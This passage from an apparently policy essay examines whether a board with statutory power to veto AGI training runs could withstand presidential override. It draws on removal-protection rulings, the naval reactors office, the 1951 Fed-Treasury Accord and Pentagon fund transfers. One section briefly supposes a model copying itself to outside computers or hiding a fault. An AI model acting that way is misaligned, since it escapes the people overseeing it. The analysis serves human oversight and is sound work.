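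The Defense Production Act does not obviously help the president against a board with statutory authority to stop a run. A rated order tells a company to deliver something ahead of other customers' orders. It does not make lawful what another statute forbids, just as a rated order for reactor parts would not give the reactor an operating license. The president's lawyers could argue that the power to promote national defense includes the power to start the run. But they would have to persuade a court that a law about industrial supply lets the president set aside a safety board, which would be difficult after the tariff ruling.

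They might do better by moving the run. If the statute governed only the government's own project, the president could use the Defense Production Act to order computing time from a private company and do the run there. If the government had used the same act to set up the project, as Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it might, the officials in charge would already know how to write the orders. Congress can close this gap by making the statute cover every training run above a set size, whoever owns the chips.

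These laws most strengthen the override argument's second premise, that the executive controls the means. Within 14 days a president could probably redirect chips and data center capacity toward the project, though not the people who know how to use them. The first premise, that he has the authority, is strong against a contractor's veto, because he can threaten compulsion or change suppliers while lawsuits continue. It is much weaker against a veto clearly established by statute, because none of these laws gives him the board's power to approve the run. He would have to rely on his claims as commander in chief or find board members who would vote yes.

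## Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

If two board members vote no, the president's simplest option may be to dismiss them. A statute can try to prevent this in two ways that are easy to confuse. A fixed term sets when an appointment ends. For-cause protection limits the reasons for which the president may end it sooner, typically to "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

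A fixed term gives a member little security without protection from dismissal. A member appointed for seven years could be dismissed after seven days. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts described the expiration date of such a term as "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor". Hundreds of federal officers serve fixed terms without this protection.

### Two rulings on one day

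In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Franklin Roosevelt needed a cause listed in the statute to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. It reasoned that the commission's work was mainly legislative and judicial in character. Congress later created dozens of similarly protected commissions.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited no statutory cause and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld her removal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

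Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do this alone, so his officers exercise his power on his behalf, and he cannot answer for them unless he can remove them. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the First Congress created the first departments, assuming that the president could dismiss their heads. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which held that Congress could not require the Senate's consent before a president fired a postmaster. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and Roberts considered all of this executive power.

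Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution does not mention removal and that for about 140 years Congress and presidents of both parties had agreed to keep some decisions at a distance from partisan politics. Her first example was managing nuclear energy. She also asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the majority's rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

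She was referring to the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms and can be removed only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook over an allegation that she had made false statements in mortgage documents before joining the board. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court voted five to four to leave in place an order keeping her in office.

Roberts also wrote that opinion, which requires that a governor learn the evidence against her and have a chance to reply before the president decides whether to dismiss her. A court can then review whether he had cause, and can keep her in office during the lawsuit if she is likely to win and meets the other requirements for an injunction. Roberts justified the exception with history. Congress chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States in 1791 and 1816 and left both largely outside the president's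 control, because the founders feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin a national bank's credit.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not define "cause" beyond requiring a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. It also did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong. Trump may try to fire her again if he follows the procedure, and Graham Steele, a former Treasury official quoted in Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*, said it "remains to be seen" how he would fare. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's existing regulatory powers are close enough to monetary policy to fall within the exception.

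### Whether approving a training run is executive power

Congress could give the AGI board's members the same protection from dismissal that FTC commissioners had, but the protection would survive only if the members' work was not executive. Their lawyers could argue that it was not, citing Roberts's remark that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". The board would regulate nobody outside the government, since its job would be to read safety cases and decide whether the government may start its own machines.

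This argument would probably fail. The postmaster in *Myers* did not regulate anyone either, and the Court held that the president could remove him. Deciding what a government program may do next, under an act of Congress, is an ordinary part of executing the law. If Congress extended the board's authority to private data centers to keep the president from moving the run to one, the board would be regulating private parties as well. A court would very likely let the president dismiss the members who refused.

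The majority left room for bodies that only investigate and inform, to help Congress. Congress could therefore probably protect members of a board from dismissal if the board only examined safety cases and reported its findings to Congress, but that board could not stop a run. Placing a board with a veto outside the Defense Department would help against the objection that it usurps military command, but would no longer make its members independent of the president.

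Supporters might instead copy the Federal Reserve's long, staggered terms and separate budget. But the exception in *Cook* depends on the Federal Reserve's historical precedents at least as much as on its design. Congress chartered a bank in 1791, but it had created nothing like a board to oversee dangerous experiments. Roberts rejected the dissent's other examples from the 1790s, including a board that inspected the Mint. The Congressional Research Service infers in *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) that the Court may look for a founding-era precedent before it accepts another exception. Giving the safety veto to the Federal Reserve itself would not help much, because Roberts took care not to endorse adding regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

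Judges are a more promising model. Ordinary federal judges hold office for life, and the U.S. Supreme Court has expressly left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal. If a court ruled on disputed safety cases, the president could not dismiss its judges for rejecting one, although they might be less able than the board to judge the evidence.

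If Congress protected the board's members anyway and a court struck the protection down, the rest of the statute would probably survive, because the Court has usually removed the offending clause and kept the agency. The board would keep its veto, but the president would control its members, and an obedient board could certify the run as safe. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, had a similar worry. He noted that Congress had given agencies great powers on the assumption that they were independent, that the president now inherits those powers, and that he can veto any attempt to take them back. Congress could reduce this risk by providing that if the members lost their protection, the board's power to approve runs would lapse and only a new law could permit one.

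### The case for letting the president dismiss them

The majority's argument about accountability is strong here. Two unelected people could hold up what the president regards as the most important program in government. Because the project would be secret, few outsiders could check their reasoning. If they were wrong and a rival gained a dangerous lead, voters could punish the president but not them.

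People who want for-cause protection for a cautious board need to accept that it would also protect a reckless one. Suppose one president fills the board with enthusiasts who approve every run, and the country then elects another who promised to slow down. The enthusiasts would keep their seats. The new president could order a halt on his own authority, but he could not get honest reviews from the board until their terms ran out.

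Roberts also doubted that insulated agencies are free of politics. He quoted a 2001 article by Kagan, now one of the dissenters, which argued that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it.

But voters can only hold a president responsible for what they know about. They might not learn of an overridden refusal in a classified project for years, and a president in his second term will not face them again. The harm from an unsafe model could also come long before the next election. These are good reasons to make a president announce and explain any dismissal of a board member, but weaker reasons to keep members in office against the wishes of every president who disagrees with them.

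### Officers and staff below the board

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, a junior member of the technical staff could halt a training run. The law on dismissing such staff is less settled. An inferior officer works under another officer, such as a department head, and Congress can allow the appointment without Senate confirmation. The Supreme Court has twice, almost a century apart, let Congress restrict the removal of certain inferior officers. *Slaughter* did not overrule those decisions, but the Congressional Research Service points out that its reasoning makes them less secure. It remains unclear whether the president could personally dismiss an officer appointed by a department head.

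Ordinary civil servants have statutory protection against arbitrary dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. A president can gain more control over them even without a ruling that broad, because civil service law already excludes many jobs that involve making or advocating policy from this protection. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands more positions into that exception. The administration could argue that the exception also covers a safety engineer who evaluates models, on the grounds that deciding when a model is safe enough is policy, even though the job might seem purely technical.

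### Watchdogs dismissed in 2025

Inspectors general investigate waste and wrongdoing inside federal agencies. A president may dismiss one for any reason, but a 2022 law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed reasons specific to the case. On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice or the reasons. Eight sued. In September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

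The notice rule may therefore be a formality for most offices. In the 14-day case, however, a 30-day delay would outlast the president's deadline, though in practice this would depend on a judge reinstating the members within days. The government would now cite *Slaughter* to argue that any compulsory wait infringes the president's power to remove subordinates at will.

Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the model for the AGI board's binding powers, had the same statutory protection as the FTC's. On June 13, 2025, the White House told Commissioner Christopher Hanson by email that it was ending his appointment immediately, four years before his term was due to end. Hanson said the dismissal was without cause and contrary to existing law. Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the commission to speed up reactor licensing. Hanson's colleagues could see that the statute had not protected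 him, although the public record does not show that he lost his job over a safety decision.

A lawsuit might not have helped him in time. Lower courts ordered the reinstatement of Slaughter and of a member of the National Labor Relations Board, but the Supreme Court blocked both orders while the cases continued. The Congressional Research Service reports that, in the labor board case, the Court thought letting a removed officer keep exercising executive power risked more harm than keeping a wrongly removed one out. Cook did better because her protection was valid. Even so, she won her injunction on September 9, 2025, 15 days after Trump's letter of dismissal, which would be one day too late in the 14-day case.

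### The director of naval reactors

The director of naval reactors, a safety official inside a military program, has kept his authority for decades with little legal protection. He is responsible for the nuclear reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers, from design to disposal, and holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. An executive order that Reagan signed in 1982 gave the director an eight-year term, and in 1984 Congress provided that the order would stay in force until changed by law.

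The order does not require a cause for dismissal. The secretaries of the navy and of energy can end a director's term early by agreement, and a president could instruct both to do so. Directors can also leave early for other reasons, as Admiral John Richardson did in 2015, when he left after less than three years to become the Navy's top officer.

Expertise and political support have done more than the fixed term to sustain the office. Its founder, Hyman Rickover, ran the program from the late 1940s until 1982 and built strong alliances in Congress. The Navy passed him over for promotion in 1951 and 1952, which would have forced him to retire, but senators intervened in 1953 and he stayed. The program also approves and trains the officers who operate its reactors, so few people in the Navy know enough to contradict the director on technical questions.

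Most importantly, the Navy needs the reactor safety that the director provides. Ports at home and abroad have to be willing to receive nuclear-powered ships, and one serious reactor accident could put the whole fleet's access at risk. The program reports that it has never had one. A secretary who overruled the director to get one submarine to sea a month sooner would be risking that access for the other ships. No president appears to have publicly ordered a reactor into service against the director's objection, so it is hard to say how the director's office would fare if one did.

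An AGI project could copy the long term of office, the two departments and the technical qualifications. The Navy's motive would be harder to copy, because in a race the board's refusal would delay what the project exists to produce. A similar motive might develop after a frightening accident, or if the model's users refused to rely on it without the board's approval.

### What a fixed term still does

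Once the president can dismiss members freely, a fixed term no longer keeps them in office, but it can still make dismissing them more politically damaging. Reporters and senators are more likely to notice when a member leaves with five years of her term remaining than when an official whose appointment has no end date leaves. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term and no for-cause protection. When Trump dismissed James Comey in May 2017, more than six years early, the reaction led the Justice Department to appoint a special counsel within eight days, but Comey was not reinstated.

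Terms can also make members more cautious about refusing. A member who hopes for a second term needs the president to nominate her again, so a single long term is safer than two short ones. With staggered terms, a new president inherits some of his predecessor's appointees, although he no longer has to keep them.

The dismissed members then need replacements. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets the president fill most senior vacancies with an acting official, usually for up to 210 days, without Senate approval. He can choose the deputy, someone the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee of the same agency. Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies after a dismissal, but presidents have used it in such cases. If a single safety director held the veto, the president could appoint an acting replacement the same day. He could also keep trying officials until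 one was willing to comply, as Nixon did at the Justice Department in October 1973.

A board is harder to refill because the 1998 act does not let the president appoint acting members to a multimember board that governs an independent agency, so each new member needs the Senate's approval. The Constitution lets him fill seats temporarily while the Senate is in recess, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a break of less than ten days is normally too short, and the Senate can avoid longer breaks by holding brief sessions. Even though *Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the board's members, Congress should make the board an independent agency in law, because he might be able to fill a committee within a department with acting members.

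The effect of dismissals then depends on the voting rule. Suppose the president dismisses the two members who voted no, leaving three who voted yes. If the statute requires approval by more than three fifths of the members in office, the three can approve the run that day. The FTC similarly continued to operate after March 2025 with only Republican members. If the statute requires four votes regardless of vacancies, the three cannot approve anything until the Senate confirms a fourth member. A willing Senate might do that within 14 days, but senators would know why the seat was empty, and the nominee would probably have to tell them how she intended to vote.

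The Congressional Research Service lists quorum and supermajority rules among the options that *Slaughter* leaves to Congress, and notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned such generally applicable procedural rules. It also warns that these rules can leave an agency unable to act. With a four-vote rule, two ordinary retirements would stop even a run that everyone considered safe, and Congress would come under pressure to relax the rule. Longer notice of retirements and prompt nominations would help, but prompt nominations depend on the president.

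The president might also try to avoid the Senate by claiming the power to make the board's decision himself. Roberts wrote that these officers "exercise the President's power, not their own". A White House lawyer could argue that, if this is literally true, the president may approve the run without the board. But *Slaughter* settled only that he may remove such officers. It did not establish that he may cast their votes, and a statute that requires four members' approval would still forbid the run without it.

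## The Federal Reserve in wartime and the 1951 Accord

A board can stop refusing the executive's requests even while it keeps its members, budget and statute. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the clearest American example. Its governors are protected from dismissal, a protection that survived the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on them, and Congress made it responsible for regulating the supply of credit. Yet in 1942 it agreed to keep the government's borrowing costs low for the war, and it did not fully end that arrangement until 1951.

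### The 1942 peg

The federal debt rose from $58 billion at the end of 1941 to $276 billion four years later, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How the Fed Managed the Treasury Yield Curve in the 1940s* (2020). The Treasury wanted to borrow this money at low, steady rates. The Federal Reserve (Fed) agreed to hold the rate on Treasury bills, which fall due within months, at 0.375 percent and to cap the rate on long-term bonds at 2.5 percent. The chronology *Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord of 1951*, from the St. Louis Fed's FRASER archive, dates the commitment to April 29, 1942.

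The Fed enforced these rates by buying government bonds. A bond that pays $2.50 a year and sells for $100 yields 2.5 percent. If investors sell and the price drops to $95, a new buyer earns more than 2.5 percent, and the Treasury has to offer a higher rate on its next bonds. The Fed prevented this by standing ready to buy, at the supported price, any bonds other investors did not want.

The Fed paid for government securities by crediting the sellers' banks with new reserves, the money that banks hold at the Fed, and extra reserves let banks lend more. A central bank cannot fix both the interest rate and the quantity of reserves, so by fixing the rate, the Fed let investors determine how much money it created. Its holdings of government securities grew from $2.25 billion to $24.26 billion during the war. Investors soon realized that the Fed's support had made long-term bonds almost as safe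 as short-term bills, though the bonds paid far more interest. They bought the bonds and left the bills to the Fed, which held three quarters of the bills by late 1945.

The Treasury and the Fed reached this arrangement by bargaining, without Congress suspending any statute or Roosevelt dismissing any governor. *Yield Curve Control in the United States, 1942 to 1951* (2021) recounts that the Treasury wanted a bill rate of 0.25 percent, while the Fed preferred something between 0.75 and 1 percent, with some flexibility. They announced the agreed bill rate but not the ceiling on long-term rates, which the financial press had worked out by the end of May. Marriner Eccles, the Fed's chairman, would rather have paid for the war with higher taxes, backed by wage and price controls. But as Romero explains in *The Treasury-Fed Accord*, he and his colleagues concluded that winning the war mattered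 most and that cheap financing was the best help they could give.

### Why the peg outlived the war

The ceiling on long-term rates lasted another five and a half years after Japan surrendered in August 1945. Accounts differ on how willingly the Fed kept it. The Cleveland Fed's *The Fed's Yield Curve Control Policy* (2016) says the Fed "effectively abdicated" in 1942, whereas the abstract of *The Treasury-Fed Accord* (2001) says the Treasury "compelled" it to continue until 1951. The first description fits the war years better and the second fits the years that followed, although much of the compulsion was a threat that the Fed imagined.

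Consumer prices rose 17.6 percent in the year to June 1947 and another 9.5 percent over the next 12 months, according to Romero. In the spring of 1947, the directors of the Philadelphia Fed urged the Board of Governors to act. The Board replied, in a passage quoted by Hetzel and Leach in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord*, that the Treasury secretary would complain to the president, who would go to Congress, and that the Fed would probably lose its "freedom of action". The Board was declining to use its independence for fear of losing it, so the effect on consumers was much the same as if it had already lost it.

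The governors also doubted that their power would do much good. The same letter said that only "monetary cranks" thought a simple monetary device could restore economic balance. Eccles blamed the inflation on wartime deficits and wanted budget surpluses instead. An AGI board could similarly become afraid to use its veto. After approving every training run for several years, its members might come to believe that a refusal would achieve little and lead to the loss of their statute.

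Meanwhile more people had come to depend on the peg. Millions of citizens had bought war bonds, whose market price would fall if rates rose. Truman, who had watched his own Liberty Bonds lose value after the First World War, thought it immoral to impose the same loss on them. Mortgage companies had built their businesses on fixed rates, and *Yield Curve Control in the United States, 1942 to 1951* finds that home loans became scarce for a time when the peg ended.

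The Fed regained a little control over interest rates. It ended the peg on Treasury bill rates in July 1947, after pressing the Treasury for well over a year, and one-year rates rose gradually from 0.875 to 1.25 percent. During a mild recession in June 1949, the Treasury accepted a public statement that the Fed would put general business conditions first. Allan Sproul, then president of the New York Fed, later wrote that the Treasury meant this to apply only when rates were falling (Sproul, in *The "Accord"* (1964)). A president could similarly praise a safety board's independence in a year when the board approved everything.

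### The disputed meeting

The Korean War began in June 1950. On August 18 the Fed raised the rate at which it lends to banks from 1.5 to 1.75 percent and decided to let one-year rates rise by an eighth of a point. This time it told the Treasury its decision instead of asking. Within the hour the Treasury announced a $13.5 billion refinancing at the old rate. Investors did not want the new notes. The Fed bought more than 80 percent of the maturing securities to spare the Treasury embarrassment and avoid leaving the government short of cash in a war, but it still defied the Treasury by selling other securities at the higher rates.

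In late November Chinese forces routed the American army in Korea, and households stocked up for a third world war. Hetzel and Leach report that consumer prices rose at an annualized rate of 21 percent from December through February. Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951, and why is it important?* gives a full-year inflation rate above 8 percent. Truman wanted the Fed to promise publicly to hold the 2.5 percent ceiling. He told Thomas McCabe, who had replaced Eccles as chairman in 1948, that letting bond prices collapse was exactly what Stalin wanted.

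On January 31, 1951, Truman became the first president to summon the whole Federal Open Market Committee, the governors and regional bank presidents who decide what the Fed buys and sells. McCabe told the members beforehand that they could agree to the president's demand or resign, and Sproul suggested asking Congress to settle the matter. Governor James Vardaman, an old friend of Truman's, said that at such a time they "ceased to be civilian officers" and that he would do whatever the commander in chief requested. Vardaman, a member of an independent board, volunteered this view the year before Truman's lawyers first made a claim of that kind to the Supreme Court, in the steel case.

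At the White House, Truman called the emergency the greatest in the country's history, greater than either world war. The committee's record contains no promise to hold rates, but the next day the president's press secretary announced that the Fed had pledged to keep government securities stable "as long as the emergency lasts", according to a news wire copied by the Treasury Department (1951). In his *Letter to the Chairman, Board of Governors, Federal Reserve System*, Truman (1951) thanked McCabe for "your assurance" that the market would stay at present levels. The White House gave the letter to the press.

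Truman's office had announced that the committee agreed, though he had not ordered it to do anything. The claim would have been hard to contradict without a record of the meeting. On February 3, Eccles gave the committee's memorandum of the meeting to three newspapers without consulting his colleagues, and the newspapers printed it the next day. He had recently written a letter of resignation but held it back. Truman had taken the chairmanship from him, but his term as a governor ran until 1958.

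The dispute over what happened never quite ended. Vardaman told the press that the memorandum misrepresented the meeting, and Treasury Secretary John Snyder later testified that McCabe had given the president an assurance about the long-term rate. The fullest histories come from people who worked for the Fed, and Sproul admits that most of the records he used were from his own side. The committee's version is still more credible, because a governor drafted the memorandum immediately after the meeting and Sproul checked it, while Truman's letter described the assurance only "as I understand it".

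### The Accord of March 4, 1951

The Fed then told the Treasury that from February 19 it would no longer support the market as before. The Treasury had to refinance old debt and expected to need new loans, and the public quarrel was unsettling investors. Snyder was in the hospital for an eye operation, so his assistant secretary, William McChesney Martin, negotiated in his place.

On March 4 the Treasury and the Fed announced "full accord" on financing the government while minimizing the creation of money to buy its debt. The Treasury offered holders of certain long-term bonds an exchange for new 2.75 percent bonds that could not be traded. The Fed promised limited support for the market during the exchange. Hetzel and Leach report that the Fed spent the agreed sum in three days and refused the Treasury's request for more. Long-term bonds that had sold for a little over $100 before the Accord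 sold for about $97 later that year.

Truman took this badly. At Snyder's urging he asked McCabe to resign, and on April 2 Martin, the Treasury's negotiator, took over as chairman. On April 11 the Council of Economic Advisers told Truman in its *Supplement to Quarterly Report* (1951) that the problem of combining fiscal and monetary policy had become "far more serious". Many people on Wall Street assumed that the Treasury had recaptured the Fed, but Martin turned out to believe in its independence. By one secondhand account, Truman met him on a New York street years later, said "traitor" and walked on.

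The Fed therefore regained its independence partly because a president misjudged his own appointee, and that independence was incomplete. *Fiscal Dominance and US Monetary Policy* finds that until mid-1975 the Fed continued "even-keel" operations, keeping markets steady while the Treasury borrowed, which somewhat compromised its own goals.

### Restoring a lapsed veto

The Fed needed no new legal power in 1951. Eccles told the committee that February that it had the power and the responsibility to stop the inflation, and that Congress could change the rules if it disagreed. He could have said the same in 1947. Restoring a lapsed veto differs from protecting one in use because the members have to explain why they are now refusing what they allowed for years.

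Visible harm gave Fed officials a reason to act, but the Board had done little in 1946–47, when prices rose faster than in the year before the Accord. The difference in 1951 was that Eccles and others had come to blame the peg itself. That January, Eccles told a congressional committee that the peg made the banking system "an engine of inflation".

The Fed also had support in Congress, though perhaps less than it later recalled. Senator Paul Douglas had chaired an inquiry whose report recommended giving the Fed primary power over credit and making the Treasury conform. In the Senate on February 22, 1951, he urged the Fed to "gird its legal loins". Sproul thought this reflected informed opinion in Congress. But Hetzel and Leach describe three other senators, all on the banking committee, pressing McCabe to do nothing while Snyder was in the hospital and to withdraw a letter the Federal Open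 Market Committee had sent to Truman. The Fed probably needed Congress only to refrain from legislating against it. Truman was poorly placed to obtain such a law. Scandals had already weakened him, and he became still more unpopular in April when he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur.

Publicity mattered because the White House was claiming that the Federal Reserve had consented, and Eccles could disprove that claim with a document. An AGI board member who gave the board's minutes to a newspaper might be disclosing classified information.

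The Fed's greatest advantage was that the Treasury needed it to buy bonds, so the Fed could win by not buying. This is even harder for an AGI board to copy, because the executive already has the chips and engineers to proceed without the board's permission. A board that started refusing again after several years of approvals would have to stop people who were used to going ahead.

### Money and models

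This mistake could also be largely corrected in monetary policy. Inflation averaged a little over 3 percent for the rest of 1951 and less than 1.5 percent in 1952, although Sproul gave the end of the peg only "a modicum of credit" for this. Prices stayed at their higher level, so people who had saved in dollars did not get their purchasing power back. But after nine years the Fed could return to its job with the same tools and much the same economy.

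A safety board might not get that chance. The project can delete a dangerous model while it holds the only copy, but once a rival has stolen the model or it has copied itself to outside computers, the board cannot undo that by refusing later. Even a model that stays under control may have helped design its successors, and the project would then have to decide how much of that work to discard.

The harm might also be much harder to see than inflation was. The government published consumer prices every month, and anyone who bought groceries could check them. No comparable index measures the danger that a series of training runs has added. A model with a serious hidden fault could work well for a year, and the project might classify its near misses. Even with a monthly price index, the Fed took almost four years after the Philadelphia directors' warning to free itself.

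### The case for deferring in wartime

A defender of the 1942 agreement can argue that the Fed was right to defer. The country was fighting for its safety, and an elected government had to borrow enormous sums. Holding out for higher rates would have made the war more expensive and might have caused a bond sale to fail. The Fed's research director, Emanuel Goldenweiser, had also given a good technical reason in June 1941. Investors who expect rates to rise will wait to lend, so a firm promise to hold rates steady could bring in money sooner. Price controls and rationing held back much of the inflation during the war.

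This defense is persuasive for 1942 to 1945 but weaker for the next five years, when the Treasury continued to claim the final say even though the war was over. It also applies poorly to an AGI project. Cheap loans helped win the war, even though they caused inflation later. A model that fails its safety case may not do what the government wants at all, so approving it could damage the war effort that the safety board meant to help. A race with a rival may also lack a clear end, such as a surrender.

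A board might still decide in a real emergency that some deference was right. Goldenweiser had suggested in 1941 that the Fed pledge its support only "for a definite period". If the pledge had had an expiry date, the Treasury would have had to ask for the peg again in 1945 and justify it in peacetime. Instead the Fed had to ask to be released from the peg, and it spent years negotiating over eighths of a percentage point in interest rates.

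## Whether a reserved safety budget can be moved or withheld

The Federal Reserve pays its costs out of its own earnings, so a president cannot cut off its money. Safety teams in a national AGI project would probably depend on annual appropriations, the laws that set how much the government may spend and on what. Congress could reserve part of the project's money for them, but that money could still be moved or withheld, depending on how Congress words the reserve and whether anyone can enforce it in time.

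### How Congress reserves money

Congress can reserve money in several ways:

- Separate line: the law gives safety work its own appropriation.
- Minimum: the law gives the project one large sum, "of which not less than" a stated amount is for safety. Managers may spend more on safety but not less.
- Ban on other use: a stated amount is "available only for" safety.
- Condition on release: the project may not spend certain money, such as its training budget, until someone certifies that it has met a safety requirement.
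- Committee report: the law gives the project one sum, and the committee that wrote the bill explains in a separate document how it expects the project to divide it.

Of these, only the committee report does not bind the executive. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously let the Indian Health Service end a program for disabled children it had funded from a lump-sum appropriation. The Court held that an agency may choose how to divide such an appropriation, and that committee reports create no legal duty.

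Congress can make a report's figures binding by writing them into the law, but a clause that merely mentions the report may not. In the law that ended the 2025 government shutdown, Congress (2025) gave an explanatory statement the "same effect" on the allocation of funds as a statement by a House-Senate conference committee, but those statements don't ordinarily bind agencies either.

Agencies usually follow the reports anyway, because the same committees write next year's budget. A project that expects to build AGI within a year or two has less reason to worry about next year's budget.

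### Reprogramming and transfer

Reprogramming moves money within one account. The executive generally needs no new law for this if the new use fits the account's purpose. By long custom the Pentagon asks the defense committees before it makes a large move, but after *Chadha* a committee's refusal has no legal force of its own. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *DOD Used Multiple Strategies to Fund Operations* (2026) that the Pentagon realigned $1.74 billion of its 2025 money to support operations on the southern border. The Pentagon transferred another $608 million.

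A transfer moves money from one account to another and always needs permission in a statute. Congress gives the Pentagon a general transfer authority each year, with a ceiling of $8 billion for fiscal year 2025 (Kogan, 2025, *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military*). The secretary of defense must find that the transfer is in the national interest, and the White House budget office must approve it. The money must go to a higher priority than its original use, the need must arise from "unforeseen military requirements", and Congress must not have denied money for the item. Kogan adds that the same bill must have funded both accounts, and that the money takes on the restrictions of the account that receives it, including that account's expiry date.

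The Pentagon's use of this authority for a border wall in 2019 showed how much discretion these tests leave the secretary. Trump had asked for $5.7 billion, and Congress gave him $1.375 billion. He signed the bill in February and declared an emergency the same day. The Pentagon then transferred $2.5 billion to its counter-drug account to build barriers for the Department of Homeland Security.

In May a federal judge in California blocked the first of this spending. He found that Congress had denied the money, and that the need was not unforeseen because Trump had talked about it for years. In July the Supreme Court let the Pentagon spend the money, in a 5–4 order, because the challengers probably had no right to sue over the transfer tests. GAO disagreed with the judge in September, even though it works for Congress. It concluded that Congress had limited what Homeland Security could spend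 on barriers, but had not denied the Pentagon's own counter-drug item. An appeals court ruled in June 2020 that the transfers were unlawful, but building continued until President Biden stopped it in January 2021. The Supreme Court never decided whether the transfers were legal.

Trump's emergency declaration also invoked the military construction power, which the Pentagon used to take $3.6 billion from 127 building projects. Lower courts ruled against that too. The power would threaten a safety budget mainly if the money was for a building, such as an isolated laboratory for testing dangerous models.

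### Research money for military pay

The government shut down on October 1, 2025, because Congress had not passed new appropriations. The accounts for military pay had expired the night before, and troops were due to be paid on October 15. Transferring money into those accounts would not have helped, because the transferred money would have expired too. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-8*, Trump (2025) cited his role as commander in chief and told Hegseth to use any unexpired funds whose purposes had a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay.

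Hegseth used research and development money, which Congress had made available for two years. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Needs to Find New Funding for Troop Pay, GOP Lawmaker Says* (2025) puts the amount at about $6.5 billion of the roughly $10 billion available. The payday at the end of October cost another $5.3 billion, including $1.4 billion of research money, according to Army Times' *Troops have been paid again but what comes next* (2025).

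Federal law lets agencies spend money only on the purposes for which Congress appropriated it. In Roll Call's *Trump’s military pay move puts Congress in the back seat on spending* (2025), a senior official defended using research money for military pay by arguing that research needs personnel and that Congress had always intended to keep the military funded. But GAO's test, as described in The Steady State's *When The Purse And The Sword Collide*, requires more than a logical relationship between the expense and the appropriation. The law must also not prohibit the expense, and no other appropriation may cover it. Military pay has its own accounts, and research money was not a lawful substitute just because they had run out. Kogan, a critic of the administration who advised Biden's budget office, calls the payments "patently illegal", and he seems to be right.

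Nobody stopped the Pentagon from using $8 billion in research funds to pay troops during the shutdown, and few politicians objected on the record because paying the troops was so popular. Kogan thinks that someone who would definitely have received the research money might have had standing to sue, but Bertuca (2025) reported in *Pentagon transfers $8B in R&D funds to pay troops amid government shutdown* that it was unclear which programs had lost it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025), the law that ended the shutdown covered obligations made during it to protect life and property and "for purposes as otherwise authorized by law", which does not clearly approve the use of research money. In *Potential violations of the Antideficiency Act* (December 2025), the legal group Democracy Forward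 asked GAO to investigate possible violations during the shutdown. Neither GAO nor a court appears to have ruled publicly on the troop pay since.

The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for officials to willfully spend money that Congress has not made available. Kogan notes that nobody has ever been prosecuted for it.

An AGI project's safety money might well sit in the same research accounts. If research money can pay soldiers because research needs people, a White House lawyer could argue that money for evaluating models can also pay for training them, because evaluation requires a trained model.

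### Withholding money until it expires

Impoundment is the executive's refusal or delay in spending money that Congress appropriated. After President Nixon repeatedly refused to fund programs he disliked, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. It lets a president defer spending for a few reasons, such as saving money through greater efficiency, but not because he dislikes the policy, and not beyond the end of the fiscal year on September 30. If he wants to cancel the money, he must ask Congress for a rescission:

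1. He sends Congress a special message and may freeze the money for 45 days. Only days of continuous session count, so long recesses stretch the period.
2. Congress can pass a bill canceling some or all of the money. Senators cannot filibuster it.
3. If Congress does not pass the bill in time, he must release the money.

A president can send Congress a rescission message fewer than 45 days before the money expires, a maneuver known as a pocket rescission. If Congress does nothing, the money expires before the president has to release it.

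The White House budget office argues that pocket rescissions are lawful because Congress expressly barred deferrals from running past the end of the year but did not do the same for rescissions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* explains. GAO replies that the act requires the executive to make the money available unless Congress cancels it, and that a president who can let money expire in effect repeals part of a law on his own. GAO has the better argument, since Congress would hardly have required its own approval for a rescission and also let the president avoid needing it by waiting until September. But the text does leave a gap, and GAO, which settled on its present view in 2018, acknowledges in an explainer on pocket rescissions that its position has changed over time.

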